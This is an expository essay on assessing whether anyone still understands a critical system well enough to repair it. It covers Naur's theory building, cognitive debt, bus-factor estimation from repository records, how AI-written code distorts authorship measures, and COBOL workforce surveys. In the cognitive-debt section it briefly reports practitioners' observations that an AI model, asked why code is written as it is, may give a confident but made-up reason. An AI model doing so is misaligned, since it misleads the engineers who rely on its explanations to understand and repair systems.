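# Measuring whether any human still understands a critical system well enough to repair it

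## What it means to understand a system well enough to repair it

A critical system is one whose failure would quickly harm many people or stop an essential service. Examples include payment networks, power grids, nuclear sites and much of the software that runs them. Every such system eventually develops a fault. Repairing it means finding the cause and restoring correct service within a stated time. Restarting a server, or swapping a part because the manual calls for it, does not count as repair here because it can work without anyone learning what went wrong.

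The people who can repair a system retire, change jobs and forget. AI agents have taken over much of the work through which programmers used to learn a system. *Skills for the future software profession* (Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray, 2026) summarizes two roundtables of researchers and industry engineers on this change. It describes software that keeps working correctly while the organization gradually loses the knowledge to modify, audit or extend it. Measuring whether this has happened to a particular system starts with working out what knowledge a repair takes.

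### Operating, following a procedure, diagnosing

A hypothetical public agency pays weekly benefits to 400,000 households through software with ten modules. The modules take in claims, check identity, keep household records, apply the eligibility rules, calculate awards, make deductions, schedule payments, send the payment file to the bank, reconcile the ledger and print letters. An operator starts the payment run every Tuesday night with little thought. When the bank rejects the file, the engineer on call looks up the error code and follows the instructions for resending it. One Tuesday, 3,000 households are paid twice, but all ten modules report success and the instructions don't cover double payments.

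*Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (Rasmussen 1983) gave the standard account of how these three situations differ. Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, studied the staff of automated industrial plants. Skill-based performance is smooth, practiced action that needs no conscious attention. In rule-based performance, a person recognizes a familiar situation and applies a stored rule, which may come from experience, a colleague or a written procedure. Knowledge-based performance is needed when no known rule applies. The person has to state the goal explicitly, think up possible plans and test them, either on the real system or on a mental model of how it works.

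Only the third kind requires understanding the system. In the other two, the people who designed the controls or wrote the instructions already did the reasoning, and the person on duty can use the result without being able to reproduce it. With the double payments, whoever is available has to do the reasoning that night.

Rasmussen's example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. One operator told Congress that he had misinterpreted a gauge because he read it in light of the emergency procedure, which covered only the accidents that the designers had anticipated. Another said that the crew were still trying to work out which procedure to follow, and that the one they needed "has not been written, in fact." The operators were trained and had procedures, but they had no way to notice that none of the procedures fitted. Noticing this takes some understanding,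 so following a procedure and diagnosing a fault are less distinct than the three labels suggest.

Whether diagnosing a fault takes reasoning or only recall also varies from person to person. Rasmussen points out that much depends on training, and a fault that puzzles one engineer may be one that a colleague dealt with last year. If an assessor uses a fault that people have met before, the test measures their memory rather than their understanding.

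### Programming as theory building

The classic account of this knowledge for software is Peter Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). Naur argued that the main product of programming is a theory of the program, which exists in the programmers' heads, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that people have a theory of an activity when they can do it well and can also explain it, argue about it and answer questions about it.

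Naur wrote that a programmer who has the theory of a program can explain how each part of it corresponds to something in the world, and the reverse. The programmer can also justify why each part is the way it is. When someone asks for a change, the programmer can see how the new demand resembles what the program already does and fit the change into the existing design.

Naur was mostly thinking about modification, but repair draws on all three abilities. People usually report a fault by its effects in the world, such as double payments to households, and someone has to trace those effects to a place in the program. If they find an odd piece of code there, they need to know whether it is the error or a deliberate provision for a rare case. Then they have to write a fix that does not break something else. In one of Naur's two cases, a team was extending another group's compiler, the program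 that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The team had the full program text and long design notes, but still made several major proposals that would have destroyed the compiler's structure. The group that wrote the compiler spotted the problem instantly.

Naur's other case is about fault-finding. A producer sold a real-time system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The producer's installation and fault-finding programmers had worked on the system full time for several years, since the design stage. They diagnosed faults almost entirely from what they already knew and from the annotated program text, and could not think of any further documentation that would help. Other groups of programmers, who ran the system at particular sites, had the documentation and full guidance from the producer's staff, but they regularly got stuck on problems that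 the fault-finders easily solved.

This evidence is only suggestive. Naur knew the cases from his own experience or from people with first-hand contact, and the people who found the faults had years of extra practice as well as a better theory, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. Naur also concluded that a new team cannot possibly rebuild the theory of a program from its documentation alone, but he based this on a philosophical argument about what people can put into rules and did not test it. An assessor needs only the weaker claim that good documents do not guarantee that a reader can repair the system, so counting documents is not enough to show that anyone can.

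### What a team knows jointly

Naur wrote of a team that possesses the theory, and the team matters a great deal in large systems. *A Field Study of the Software Design Process for Large Systems* (Curtis, Krasner and Iscoe, 1988) reports interviews with staff from 17 large projects. One of the three main problems it identified was "the thin spread of application domain knowledge", meaning that few of the people building a system knew much about the activity it was meant to serve. Ralph Johnson, on a programmers' wiki page with the same title as the study, quotes a further finding that on about a third of the projects one person, usually a senior engineer, had remarkable control over the direction and outcome. Colleagues sometimes described this person as the one who had saved the system.

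The study concerned design, and repair may differ. Still, it suggests that an assessor who looks for one person who understands everything is setting a standard that large projects did not meet even in the 1980s. It also suggests that a team's knowledge may be so unevenly distributed that losing one person removes much of it.

Repair understanding is the knowledge needed to repair a system when it fails in a way no procedure covers. The people an organization can call on need to have this knowledge jointly. Adding up what each person knows will overstate what the group understands. Suppose one engineer at an agency knows the module that schedules payments and another knows the module that sends the bank file, but neither knows what happens when the bank's acknowledgment arrives late and the scheduler sends the file again. They also have to know whom to ask. Psychologists call this shared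 knowledge of who knows what "transactive memory", and a team can lose it even when every member's own knowledge stays intact.

### Cognitive debt

Software engineers have recently adopted the term "cognitive debt" for a shortage of this joint knowledge. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Margaret-Anne Storey (2026) defines it as the erosion of shared understanding of a software system over time, and treats it as a property of a team and a project. She distinguishes it from technical debt, which is the future work created by shortcuts in the code, and from intent debt, which is the absence of any written record of what the system is for and why its makers built it as they did.

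Storey's example is a student team that was building a product in a one-semester course. By week eight, their simplest changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code. When Storey questioned them, nobody on the team could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines the debt slightly differently, as the accumulated gap between the understanding available to a person or team and the understanding that their current or future work requires. An agency that bought its payment software last month and never understood it has a large gap but no erosion. The gap is the better thing to measure, because an assessor needs a statement of the work, which anyone can write, rather than a record of what the team used to know, which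 few organizations will have. A figure for the gap is meaningful only once someone has specified what the team must be able to do.

Tavantzis and colleagues studied how working programmers describe the problem by reviewing what they call grey literature, which includes blog posts, company articles and other writing that is mostly not peer reviewed. Between May and September 2026 they searched Google and several platforms where programmers publish, followed references backward, added items they had saved themselves and ran one search with an AI model. Of the 135 candidates they found, 92 passed screening for relevance. They scored each of these from 0 to 2 on authority, evidence, objectivity, currency and purpose, and kept the 76 that scored at least 5 out of 10. Fifty-eight of these were articles by individual practitioners. From each source they extracted short statements about the debt's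 signs, causes and consequences and what people do about it, then grouped the statements into themes.

One theme is that the debt is hidden. Programmers report that "the code works, the tests pass, the features ship" while their understanding declines, and that they notice only when they have to change something or deal with an incident. Tests don't reveal the loss because they compare what a program does with what somebody expected it to do, so a team that knows its code thoroughly and a team that has never read it get the same result. Some sources add that polished code is easy to mistake for code that someone has understood, and that an AI model, when asked why the code is as it is, may produce a confident but made-up reason.

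People may not notice the gap in their own understanding either. Storey cites an experiment in which people who accepted AI answers with little scrutiny became more confident even when the answers were wrong.

The review cannot show how common cognitive debt is, a limit stated in the paper itself, because it describes patterns in practitioners' accounts and reports no frequencies. Its search string required phrases such as "cognitive debt" or "lack of understanding", which programmers who had noticed no such lack had little reason to use in a post. Many of the accounts also responded to a blog post published in February 2026 by Storey, one of the review's nine authors, so the 76 accounts cannot be treated as independent. The finding that the gap stays hidden is better supported than the rest, because it follows from what tests are. Naur had reached it by 1985. He called a program dead once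 the team that held its theory had dissolved, and observed that a dead program may keep running and producing useful results until someone asks for a change that nobody can intelligently make.

### A claim that can fail

If a smoothly running system is no evidence that anyone understands it, an assessor has to look for evidence deliberately. The question "does anyone still understand the payment system?" is too vague to test, because almost any observation is compatible with a yes. It becomes testable once the assessor specifies the system, the class of fault, the people who would repair it, the aids they can use and the time they have.

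Suppose that the invented agency has six engineers on its on-call list, that an AI agent has written most of the changes to the software for two years, and that the payment run starts at ten at night and has to reach the bank by six in the morning. The claim might read:

> At least nine times out of ten, any two of the six on-call engineers can find the cause of a fault they have never seen and restore correct payments within eight hours. The fault makes the live ten-module system pay wrong amounts or pay nobody. The two engineers work without AI, but they can use the source code, manuals, logs and ordinary debugging tools, and they can help each other.

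Each of the five parts closes off a way of passing without the understanding in question.

| Part of the claim | Choice in the invented example | What could pass for success if the assessor left it open |
|---|---|---|
| System | The live version, all ten modules | Engineers repair a training copy that is two years out of date |
| Class of fault | New to the engineers; payments wrong or missing | Engineers fix a fault from last year's incident log |
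| People | Any two of the six on call | The agency telephones the retired designer |
| Aids | Code, manuals, logs, debugging tools, each other; no AI | The AI agent finds the cause and the engineers approve its fix |
| Time | Eight hours | Engineers find the cause after three weeks |

The pass mark is nine in ten because nobody could check every case. Six engineers form 15 pairs. A fault may lie inside one of the ten modules or at one of up to 45 boundaries between two modules, which makes up to 55 locations. That gives up to 825 combinations of engineer pair and fault location, even before varying the fault itself. At up to eight hours each, testing every combination once could take 6,600 hours. An assessor can only test a sample, so the result will be an estimate.

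The agency may want to know both whether its staff can repair the system unaided and whether they can repair it with their usual AI tools, since the answers differ. People disagree about whether unaided repair should be required. Storey reports the view that teams often do not need the understanding it takes, much as managers have always had to trust the people under them.

One of the articles in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues concedes that none of the metrics it discusses measures human understanding directly. Some kinds of evidence do come closer than others. From the most indirect to the most direct, an assessor can use:

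1. **Records** of who wrote, reviewed or last changed each module. These are a proxy, something easy to observe that stands in for something hard to observe, and a weaker one where an AI agent wrote the code.
2. **Statements** that engineers and managers make, in surveys and interviews, about who knows what.
3. **Tests** in which engineers answer questions about the system or look for faults that the assessor has planted in a copy.
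4. **Drills** in which the people on call have to restore service, against the clock, with AI or other automation switched off.
5. **Incidents**, in which the live system has failed and whoever was available had to repair it.

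## Counting who knows the code from work records

Programmers keep the source code of most serious software in a version-control system such as Git, which stores each change, called a commit, with its date and the name and email address of whoever submitted it. The files and their full history make up a repository. These records are convenient for an assessor because they already exist, and a script can process years of them without taking up engineers' time.

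The figure people most often extract from work records is the bus factor, or truck factor, which is the smallest number of people whose departure would stall a project. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) quotes a 1994 message to the mailing list of the Python programming language. The writer had just come from a meeting where the main objection to using Python was that it depended on its creator, Guido van Rossum, and people wanted to know whether the language would survive without him.

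A repository doesn't directly show whether a project would stall, so any method has to define stalling in terms of data the repository does contain. Avelino and colleagues assume that a project will be seriously delayed or end once fewer than half of its source files have an author who is still with the project. Several later estimators build on their method or use it as a baseline.

### From commits to a bus factor

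The calculation has five steps.

1. List the source files in the latest version of the system, leaving out documentation, images and code copied in from other projects.
2. Merge aliases, so that one person who has used several names or email addresses counts once.
3. Trace the history of each file, through any renaming, to find who created it and who has changed it.
4. Score how strongly each developer counts as an author of each file.
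5. Remove the developer who is an author of the most files, then the next, and stop as soon as fewer than half of the files have an author left. The number of people removed is the bus factor.

By an "author" Avelino and colleagues mean someone who will be able to maintain the file from now on, which may or may not be the person who created it. The score they use to find such people, the degree of authorship (DOA), comes from earlier research on other systems:

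DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 FA + 0.164 DL − 0.321 ln(1 + AC)

FA, for first authorship, is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL, for deliveries, is the number of changes the developer has made to the file. AC, for acceptances, is the number of changes everyone else has made to it. Because the formula takes the natural logarithm (ln) of AC, the first few changes by other people lower a developer's score more than later ones do.

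A developer counts as an author of a file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file. Since 3.293 is also the constant in the formula, developers reach it only if their credit for creating and changing the file at least equals the deduction for other people's work. Someone who changed a colleague's file once will normally fall short. Avelino and colleagues chose these thresholds after inspecting 120 files from six popular projects and comparing the results with a ranking of developers by how many lines they were the last to modify. Of the authors they selected, 64% ranked first and 91% ranked in the top three.

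One engineer created a file in the invented agency's payment-scheduling module and has changed it 10 times, while a colleague has changed it 20 times.

| Engineer | FA | DL | AC | DOA | Share of highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | 1 | 10 | 20 | 3.293 + 1.098 + 1.640 − 0.977 = 5.05 | 0.87 |
| Colleague | 0 | 20 | 10 | 3.293 + 0 + 3.280 − 0.770 = 5.80 | 1.00 |

The creator and the colleague both count as authors. The creator would lose that status only when the colleague made a 26th change. If the colleague stops at 20, the creator remains an author indefinitely. The formula contains no dates, so someone who last opened the file fifteen years ago scores the same as someone who worked on it last week.

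To illustrate the final step, suppose that each of the agency's ten modules is a single file, and that one engineer is the sole author of five, a second of three and a third of two. Removing the first engineer leaves five modules with an author. The method stops only when fewer than half have one, so it also removes the second engineer. Two modules still have an author, and the bus factor is 2. The rule for the borderline case matters with numbers this small. *A Comparison of Three Algorithms for Computing Truck Factors* (Ferreira, Valente and Ferreira, 2017) prints a version of the same method that stops once half of the files have lost all their authors, which would give a bus factor of 1.

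### Choices that inflate the number

The bus factor can change greatly depending on which files are counted. Users of Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs, have contributed thousands of short installation recipes, one for each piece of software. Avelino and colleagues calculated a bus factor of 250 with the recipes included and 2 without them. Both figures credit the files to the right people, but the method gives every file equal weight, so somebody has to decide which files the system can't do without. If forty clerks had written letter templates that made up most of the invented agency's files, and one engineer had written the eligibility rules, the agency would have a high bus factor even though only one person knew why households qualify.

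Unmerged aliases also make a project look safer than it is, since one person with three email addresses looks like three people. Avelino and colleagues merge accounts that share an email address or whose names differ by no more than one character, such as "Bob.Rob" and "Bob Rob". *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) measures the effect of more thorough merging on 189.9 million projects. It uses a simpler bus factor, the smallest number of developers who together made half of a project's commits. Merging raised the share of projects that rest on one developer from 90.15% to 96.48%. The number of projects with a bus factor of 2 or more fell from 18.7 million to 6.7 million, so nearly two-thirds of the projects that seemed to have a second key person had only one. A collection that large presumably includes many hobby projects, so the increase after merging is more informative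 than the share itself.

The order of removal can also make the result too high. In another invented arrangement of the ten modules, two engineers jointly wrote four, and two others each wrote three alone. The method removes the joint authors first because they have the most modules, then one of the others, and arrives at 3. But if the two sole authors left, six modules would have no author, so the right answer is 2.

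Finding the true minimum is NP-hard, so no known procedure does it quickly for every large project. Piccolo (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Heuristics for Bus-Factor Estimation*, tested several shortcuts on 1,000 artificial projects, each with 1,000 to 2,000 people. Removing people in order of their file count never produced the lowest figure. Its result was on average 15% above the best that any of the shortcuts found, and in the worst case 2.37 times as high. A small team can find the true minimum by having a computer check every possible group, since six engineers form only 63.

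### What developers make of it

Avelino and colleagues ran their method on 133 popular projects on GitHub, where many open-source programmers keep their code. The bus factor was 2 or lower in 65% of the projects, including 34% where it was 1. The highest value was 57, for the core of the Linux operating system. To check these results, they posted questions publicly to 114 of the projects and kept the answers from 62 where at least one of the ten most active contributors had replied.

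The projects' developers were asked whether the people the method had picked out were the main developers, and whether the project would be in trouble without them. Excluding unclear answers, developers of 84% of the projects agreed at least partly that the method had picked the main developers. Only 53% agreed at least partly that losing them would mean trouble. Counting only full agreement, the figures drop to 53% and 42%.

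So the method is better at identifying the main authors than at predicting what would happen if they left, which is what the bus factor is meant to predict. Of the 27 projects whose developers rejected the prediction, 21 said that other people could take over. Two projects had already lost their only key developer and were carrying on, though one had gone a long time with unresolved problems before somebody offered to maintain it. Many of the other objections were that people who had written most of the code years earlier, and had since moved on, were still at the top of the list. A developer of the programming language Clojure added that once code is old enough, even its original author has to approach it afresh.

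Ferreira and colleagues then compared this method with two others on 35 projects whose developers had supplied a bus factor. This method matched the developers' number for 71% of the projects. A method that counts each person's share of the commits to a file matched it for 69%, and one that removes random groups of people matched it for 34%. The first method matched the developers' number for all 20 projects with a bus factor of 1, but for only 4 of the 13 with a bus factor between 2 and 5.

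Even the 71% is generous, because in 20 of the 35 cases the "true" value came from developers who had seen this method's answer in the earlier survey and agreed with it. Ferreira and colleagues argue that this did not bias the comparison, because leading developers had confirmed every value. But accepting a plausible number is easier than arriving at it unprompted. The researchers also found a kind of key person that counting commits would miss. One of the 15 people whose loss would have hurt Symfony, a toolkit for building websites, ranked 22nd by commits and was known for proposals that drew hundreds of comments.

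The choice of authorship score can also change the result drastically. In 2016 Avelino and colleagues put the bus factor of Rails, another web toolkit, at 9. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (Cury and Avelino, 2025) used the same removal procedure but got 455 with a different score, based on lines added, file creation, file size and the time since a developer's last commit. Rails had gained contributors in the meantime, but surely not enough to make it fifty times as resilient. An assessor can't judge whether a bus factor of 6 is good or bad without knowing which method produced it, and should compare only figures from the same method.

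### When the key people do leave

The best evidence that the bus factor matters comes from projects that lost all their key developers, the people it counts. In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) studied 1,932 popular GitHub projects, 57% of which had a bus factor of 1. They recalculated the set of key developers for each year of a project's life, and treated a developer as gone if their last commit came at least a year before the project's most recent one. At some point, 315 projects (16%) lost all their key developers. Of those, 128 (41%) continued, meaning they gained at least one new key developer. Most of these (86%) gained only one.

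Both definitions are rough. The one-year rule would have wrongly counted 18% of key developers as gone, because they were inactive for more than a year and then returned. Some of the 187 projects that did not recover may no longer have been needed. In *Bus Factor In Practice*, Jabrayilzade, Tüzün and colleagues (2022) point out that departures may mark the end of such a project.

Naur doubted that a new team could rebuild the theory of a program from its documentation. Newcomers can at least take over the work. In 48% of these projects that continued, the new key developers included someone who had never contributed before the loss. But they had more than documentation to help them. In a survey of 33 people who took over, the most common motive was that they already used the software, and the most common help was a friendly and active owner or team member. That help won't be available if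 the last person who knew the system has died or won't respond.

The recoveries were also slow by the standards of a critical system. Just under two-thirds happened within a year of the loss and others took up to four years, whereas the invented agency has eight hours. Continued development also doesn't show that anyone can repair a project, because a new maintainer can write enough code to count as a key developer without ever tracing an unfamiliar fault.

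Many of the open-source packages that other systems build on depend on one person. Open Source Security (2025), a blog and podcast, counted maintainers using a public catalog of 11.8 million projects. About 7 million had a single maintainer, and the catalog listed no maintainer count for another 4 million. Even among the roughly 13,000 packages downloaded more than a million times a month from npm, the main registry of JavaScript code, about half had one maintainer.

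A listed maintainer may no longer respond to anyone. *weekend at bernies* (2026), a blog post, sorts the 5,874 repositories behind the most heavily used open-source packages by whether anyone responds. It counts 48.8% as active and 20.2% as dormant, meaning that development has more or less stopped but somebody with authority has reacted to something in the past year. It counts another 12.1% as dead, because either the owner had formally archived the repository or people had reported problems or proposed changes and nobody with authority had reacted to any of them. In the remaining 18.9%, nobody had reported a problem or proposed a change. The post also found 1,414 dormant or dead packages with only one account that could publish a new version. A stranger could diagnose a fault in one of these packages and write a correct fix that may never reach the people who need it. The invented agency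 would have the same problem if only one of its six engineers held the password for installing new software on the live system, and no authorship score would reveal it.

None of these counts includes the chance that a given person will leave. Some employers estimate that chance separately for each member of staff, as in the knowledge audits at nuclear sites.

### Adding reviews, meetings and discussion

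Counting commits misses people who know a system well but rarely write code for it, such as a senior engineer who spends most of the week reviewing other people's changes. Jabrayilzade and colleagues built a version of the bus factor that includes such work. An engineer earns credit for each commit to a file and half as much for each review of somebody else's commit. Time spent in meetings related to a commit can earn as much credit as making the commit. This credit halves about every five months. They also surveyed 269 engineers about how long it takes to lose half of one's knowledge of a file. The median estimate was four months, though the answers varied widely.

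The extra data made little difference. On 13 JetBrains projects, the new version's bus factor differed from the engineers' estimates by an average of 5.46 people, compared with 5.80 for the method of Avelino and colleagues. Only 14 engineers supplied estimates, and they disagreed about the larger projects. They also named the key people for eight projects. The two methods produced identical lists for seven of those, mainly because there was little review data to distinguish them. These results therefore provide almost no evidence about whether reviews are a good indicator of knowledge.

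The researchers handled meetings crudely. They had no record of what people discussed, so they counted any meeting that a commit's author had attended within a week of the commit, unless the meeting's description contained a word such as "seminar" or "random". An engineer could get credit for a change to the deductions module by attending a budget meeting with the person who made it.

More fundamentally, most survey respondents thought a project would be in trouble with less than 20% of its files abandoned, whereas the standard method uses a limit of 50%. A lower limit would produce lower bus factors. Ferreira and colleagues had found that the 50% limit best matched what developers told them, but mostly for projects whose developers had already endorsed a figure based on it.

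Butler, O'Keeffe and Dash (2025), in *Measuring Software Resilience Using Socially Aware Truck Factor Estimation*, estimated the bus factor without using authorship data. Their estimator, SNet, builds a network from who asks whom for a review, who reviews and comments on whose work, and who receives which task. It excludes automated accounts and selects the people with the most connections. They tested it against developers' answers in the two earlier surveys. SNet was the best of four methods at identifying the key people, with a median score of 0.8, where 1 means finding all of them and nobody else. The 2016 method still had the smallest average error in estimating the bus factor, largely because it did well on projects with one key person. SNet did better on projects with two to five. Social data seem to help with larger teams, where some of the key people have stopped writing code.

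### When an AI agent wrote the code

In the invented agency described earlier, three engineers wrote five, three and two modules, and the bus factor was 2. An AI agent now replaces all ten modules with new files, and five engineers each merge two, accepting them into the live system. If the repository credits whoever did the merging, each of the five counts as the sole author of two modules. Removing one person leaves eight modules with an author, removing two leaves six, and removing three leaves four. The bus factor has risen to 3, although nobody has learned anything and some of what the three original engineers knew was about code that no longer runs.

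If the repository credits the agent instead, the method returns a bus factor of 1, counting the agent as the one developer whose loss would stall the project. Removing the agent from the list of developers gives 0, which is a fair count of the people who wrote the code. But it could miss someone who understands the code, because one of the five may have studied every line before accepting it.

How badly this distorts a real bus factor depends on how much of the code AI wrote. Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, cites industry data showing that most developers use an AI coding tool every week and that the rate at which AI-written code enters repositories has risen steeply over two years, but those data don't give the AI-written share of any particular system. Cury and Avelino searched GitHub in November 2024 for source files in which a programmer had left a link to a ChatGPT conversation,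 and found that on average 39% of the code had come word for word from the chatbot. Most of those projects had a single contributor, and the figure describes people copying from a chat window. Agents now plan, write and correct whole changes, so 39% is a poor guide to the share in 2026.

An agency is better off measuring the share of its own code that AI wrote. If AI agents submit work under their own names, or the tools label their commits, a script can count those lines. The result is a minimum, because code that an engineer pasted from an AI chat carries no label.

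Cury and Avelino used their 39% to simulate how the bus factor would change if programmers got no credit for AI-written lines. They took 24 well-known projects, randomly selected 10% to 50% of each developer's files, and subtracted 39% of the lines the developer had added to those files. Of the 120 bus factors they calculated, 87 changed, and 86 of those fell, typically by two people. The simulation shows that the bus factor is sensitive to who gets credit for code, but it can't show that understanding fell, because Cury and Avelino assumed that programmers learn less from code they copy and did not test any programmers.

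Wheeler, an independent researcher, argues that no such correction can work, because every measure in this family depends on the inference that whoever wrote the code understands it. Programmers forget things and paste in code they haven't read, so the inference was never perfect. It held up well enough because code generally got into a repository only when a person wrote it, and writing anything substantial forced that person to build a theory of it in Naur's sense, at least for a while. Merging an agent's code doesn't require anyone to build such a theory, so the same repository entry may come from an engineer who understands the module completely, partly or not at all.

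Wheeler argues that work records can't reveal whether people understood the code they touched, however the records are weighted. Giving more credit for long reviews, or none for merges that went through too quickly for anyone to have read the code, doesn't add the missing information. A replacement measure has to use evidence of what people can do, such as predicting how the system will behave or finding where a change belongs. Wheeler also predicts that teams with a healthy bus factor but poor measured understanding will struggle with unfamiliar incidents, though nobody can test this until there is a way to measure understanding for whole teams.

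Wheeler's argument is convincing about code that an agent wrote and an engineer merely accepted, but it goes too far in claiming that authorship and understanding are no longer correlated. A given record is compatible with any level of understanding, but that was also true of human-written code, and it does not make every level equally likely. Engineers who merge an agent's changes to a module every week may well know more about it, on average, than engineers who have never opened it. Wheeler offers no data on how much more. An organization could find out by testing some of its engineers on some of its modules and checking how well merges and reviews predict their scores. If these records predict the scores well, reweighting them would make them useful. But the weights would have to come from the test, so Wheeler's main point, that the records alone can't provide them, would still hold.

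Wheeler accepts that the old inference still holds for code that people write themselves. If agents have rewritten six of the invented agency's modules and left four alone, the bus factor of those four still means what it did before. The inference is harder to make when people and agents have worked on the same file. An engineer who wrote 60% of the eligibility rules must once have understood a good deal about them, but the fault may be in the other 40%, or in how the two parts interact. The standard score can't separate the engineer's part from the agents' part, because it counts changes rather than lines.

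Reviews are the most promising exception. Wheeler treats the depth of a review as one more fact about what somebody touched, but a reviewer who writes that a change will pay people twice if the bank's acknowledgment arrives late has shown some understanding of the system. An approval with no comment shows almost none. The estimators described above miss this difference because they count reviews and comments without considering their content. Reading the comments would help, but only if the reviewer wrote them. Although SNet excludes automated accounts, it would still count a comment that an AI model drafted and an engineer posted under their own name. Meeting attendance is harder to delegate to software, but it is weak evidence of understanding.

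For code that agents write, work records are more useful as a warning that nobody understands it than as reassurance that somebody does. If nobody on the invented agency's on-call list has written, reviewed or discussed the deductions module, the agency has good reason to test its engineers on that module first. One of them could still have learned it by reading. Five engineers' names on the module's merges would not be a reason to skip the test.

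## Surveying the workforce of a sector or country: the case of COBOL

Work records cover one organization's code, and outsiders can rarely see them. A government that wants to know whether a whole sector can still repair its systems usually has to ask people. The best-known such surveys are about programs written in COBOL (Common Business-Oriented Language). The language dates from 1959 and is suited to processing huge numbers of similar records.

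Banks depend on COBOL for ATM transactions and payroll (Fortune, 2023). Since 1973, the US government has processed student aid applications with a system that contains about a million lines of COBOL. According to the trade magazine TechChannel, the Social Security Administration has 60 million lines of COBOL and the tax agency has 50 million. Much of this code runs on mainframes, large computers built to handle transactions in bulk without interruption.

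COBOL became the standard example of fading knowledge because so many people depend on systems written in it and so few young programmers choose to learn it. In April 2020, New Jersey appealed for volunteers who knew the language. In the blog post *60*, Dr. Drang (2020) pointed out that the news coverage repeated a story from 1999, in which only retired and nearly retired people still knew COBOL. If that had been true in 1999, the experts of 2020 would have been in their eighties and nineties, so somebody younger must have learned COBOL in the meantime. This is a good reason to check where claims about the workforce come from, though it doesn't prove that enough people learned the language.

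### Who answered, and who paid

One of the most careful COBOL surveys, *Appraisal of Federal Government Cobol Standards and Software Management* (Deutsch, 1976), is fifty years old. It started from a government inventory of federal computer installations and kept those in the US that could run a modern version of COBOL. The National Bureau of Standards then sent questionnaires to 190 of these, chosen at random, and got 142 back, including five that said only that the questions didn't apply. Deutsch cited a rule of thumb that at least 80% of questionnaires must come back before the results can represent the whole group, because people who don't reply may differ from those who do. The response was below 80%, so Deutsch did not claim that the results represented all federal installations.

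Recent surveys have bigger samples but weaker methods. *How much COBOL is really out there?* (Mortimer and Airey, 2024) presents a survey that the software company Micro Focus commissioned to estimate how much COBOL is in use. The Open Mainframe Project, an industry body, also tried to estimate this, and TechChannel's *Special Report* gives the results. The software company BMC surveys mainframe staff every year (BMC, 2025).

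| Whom it surveyed | Who ran or paid for it | How it recruited them | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal computer installations, 1976 | National Bureau of Standards | Random sample from a government inventory | 142 of 190 |
| COBOL users in 49 countries, 2021 | Micro Focus, which sells COBOL software | Open to anyone | 1,104 |
| COBOL users, 2021 | Open Mainframe Project | Social media, user groups and personal contacts | "Hundreds" |
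| Mainframe staff and managers, 2025 | BMC, which sells mainframe software | Email invitations | More than 1,000 |

A survey of a thousand volunteers can be less reliable than one of 142 randomly chosen sites, because nobody knows whom the volunteers represent. Surveys of current users also miss organizations that have stopped using the technology. In BMC's survey, 97% of respondents viewed the mainframe positively, but companies that disliked it enough to get rid of it had no reason to take part.

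A vendor that sponsors a survey can get honest answers and still choose which questions to ask and which results to publicize. BMC celebrated a new generation of mainframe staff when it announced its 2025 survey. In June of that year, Forrester's *The Total Economic Impact™ Of BMC AMI DevX* (2025), which BMC paid for, named staffing as the one key challenge for companies with mainframes. Customers who believe the first message will keep their mainframes, and those who believe the second may buy labor-saving tools.

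Some respondents also answer questions they know little about. The Open Mainframe Project asked whether programmers maintained an organization's COBOL in its own country or abroad. All the respondents who only used the applications said that it was a mixture, while in every other job category more than half said that all the work was done domestically. The *Special Report* concludes that the users were guessing. In the same survey, 37.5% of government respondents were not sure whether their organization had concerns about COBOL staffing.

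### A younger workforce, or younger respondents?

TechChannel's *Mainframers Are Getting Younger, and Other Takeaways From BMC’s Annual Survey* reports that people aged 18 to 49 made up about 80% of the mainframe workforce in 2025, up from 53% in 2018. The share aged 18 to 29 rose from 1% to 15%.

BMC's announcement groups people by generation instead, and reports that the combined share of millennials and Gen Z rose from 37% in 2018 to 66% in 2025. That comparison exaggerates the change. The oldest millennials were about 37 in 2018 and about 44 in 2025, so the category covered a wider range of ages in the later survey. Its share would have grown even if the workforce's age distribution had stayed the same.

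The figures for people under 50 don't have this problem, but they imply a lot of departures. In 2018, 47 of every 100 mainframe staff were 50 or older, compared with only about 20 of every 100 in 2025. If the workforce stayed the same size, at least 27 of those 47 left within seven years. The true number would be higher, because some of their younger colleagues turned 50 during that time.

That much turnover is possible, but a change in who opened BMC's emails would produce the same figures. The Arcati survey, the other annual survey of mainframe users, shows how easily this can happen. *Mainframe Workforce Signals Are Shifting in 2026* (Hendley, 2026) describes it as independent of vendors. People with more than 30 years' experience dominated the 2025 edition, while the largest groups in the 2026 edition had 6 to 10 and 11 to 20 years. No workforce changes that fast, and Planet Mainframe's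 *Arcati 2026* (2026) warns that the shift probably reflects who took part. The sample may also be small, since the report's percentages for respondents' roles are consistent with about 105 answers. The 8.6% who were application programmers would then be about nine people.

The change BMC reported took place over seven years rather than one, so some of it is probably real. But it may not be good news. Younger staff can stay longer, but they have had less time to learn the systems, and the people who left may have taken knowledge with them. The mainframe workforce also doesn't consist mainly of COBOL programmers. According to BMC's survey, Java is now the most popular language on the mainframe, and C++ and Python are also ahead of COBOL. Eric Odell, a marketing director at BMC, told TechChannel that companies often write the parts that change frequently in newer languages and leave the stable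 core in COBOL. If new recruits work mostly on the changing parts, the workforce could get younger while fewer people understand the core.

### Where the familiar numbers come from

Articles about COBOL often say that its programmers are 58 years old on average and that a tenth of them retire each year. Fujitsu's *What's the future for COBOL?* (2020) credits these figures to IBM. Hypercubic, a company that sells AI tools for mainframes, credits them to Phil Teplitzky, whom it calls a workforce researcher, and dates them to 2019. TechChannel's *Closing the COBOL Programming Skills Gap* gives both figures without a source and goes on to promote a COBOL course.

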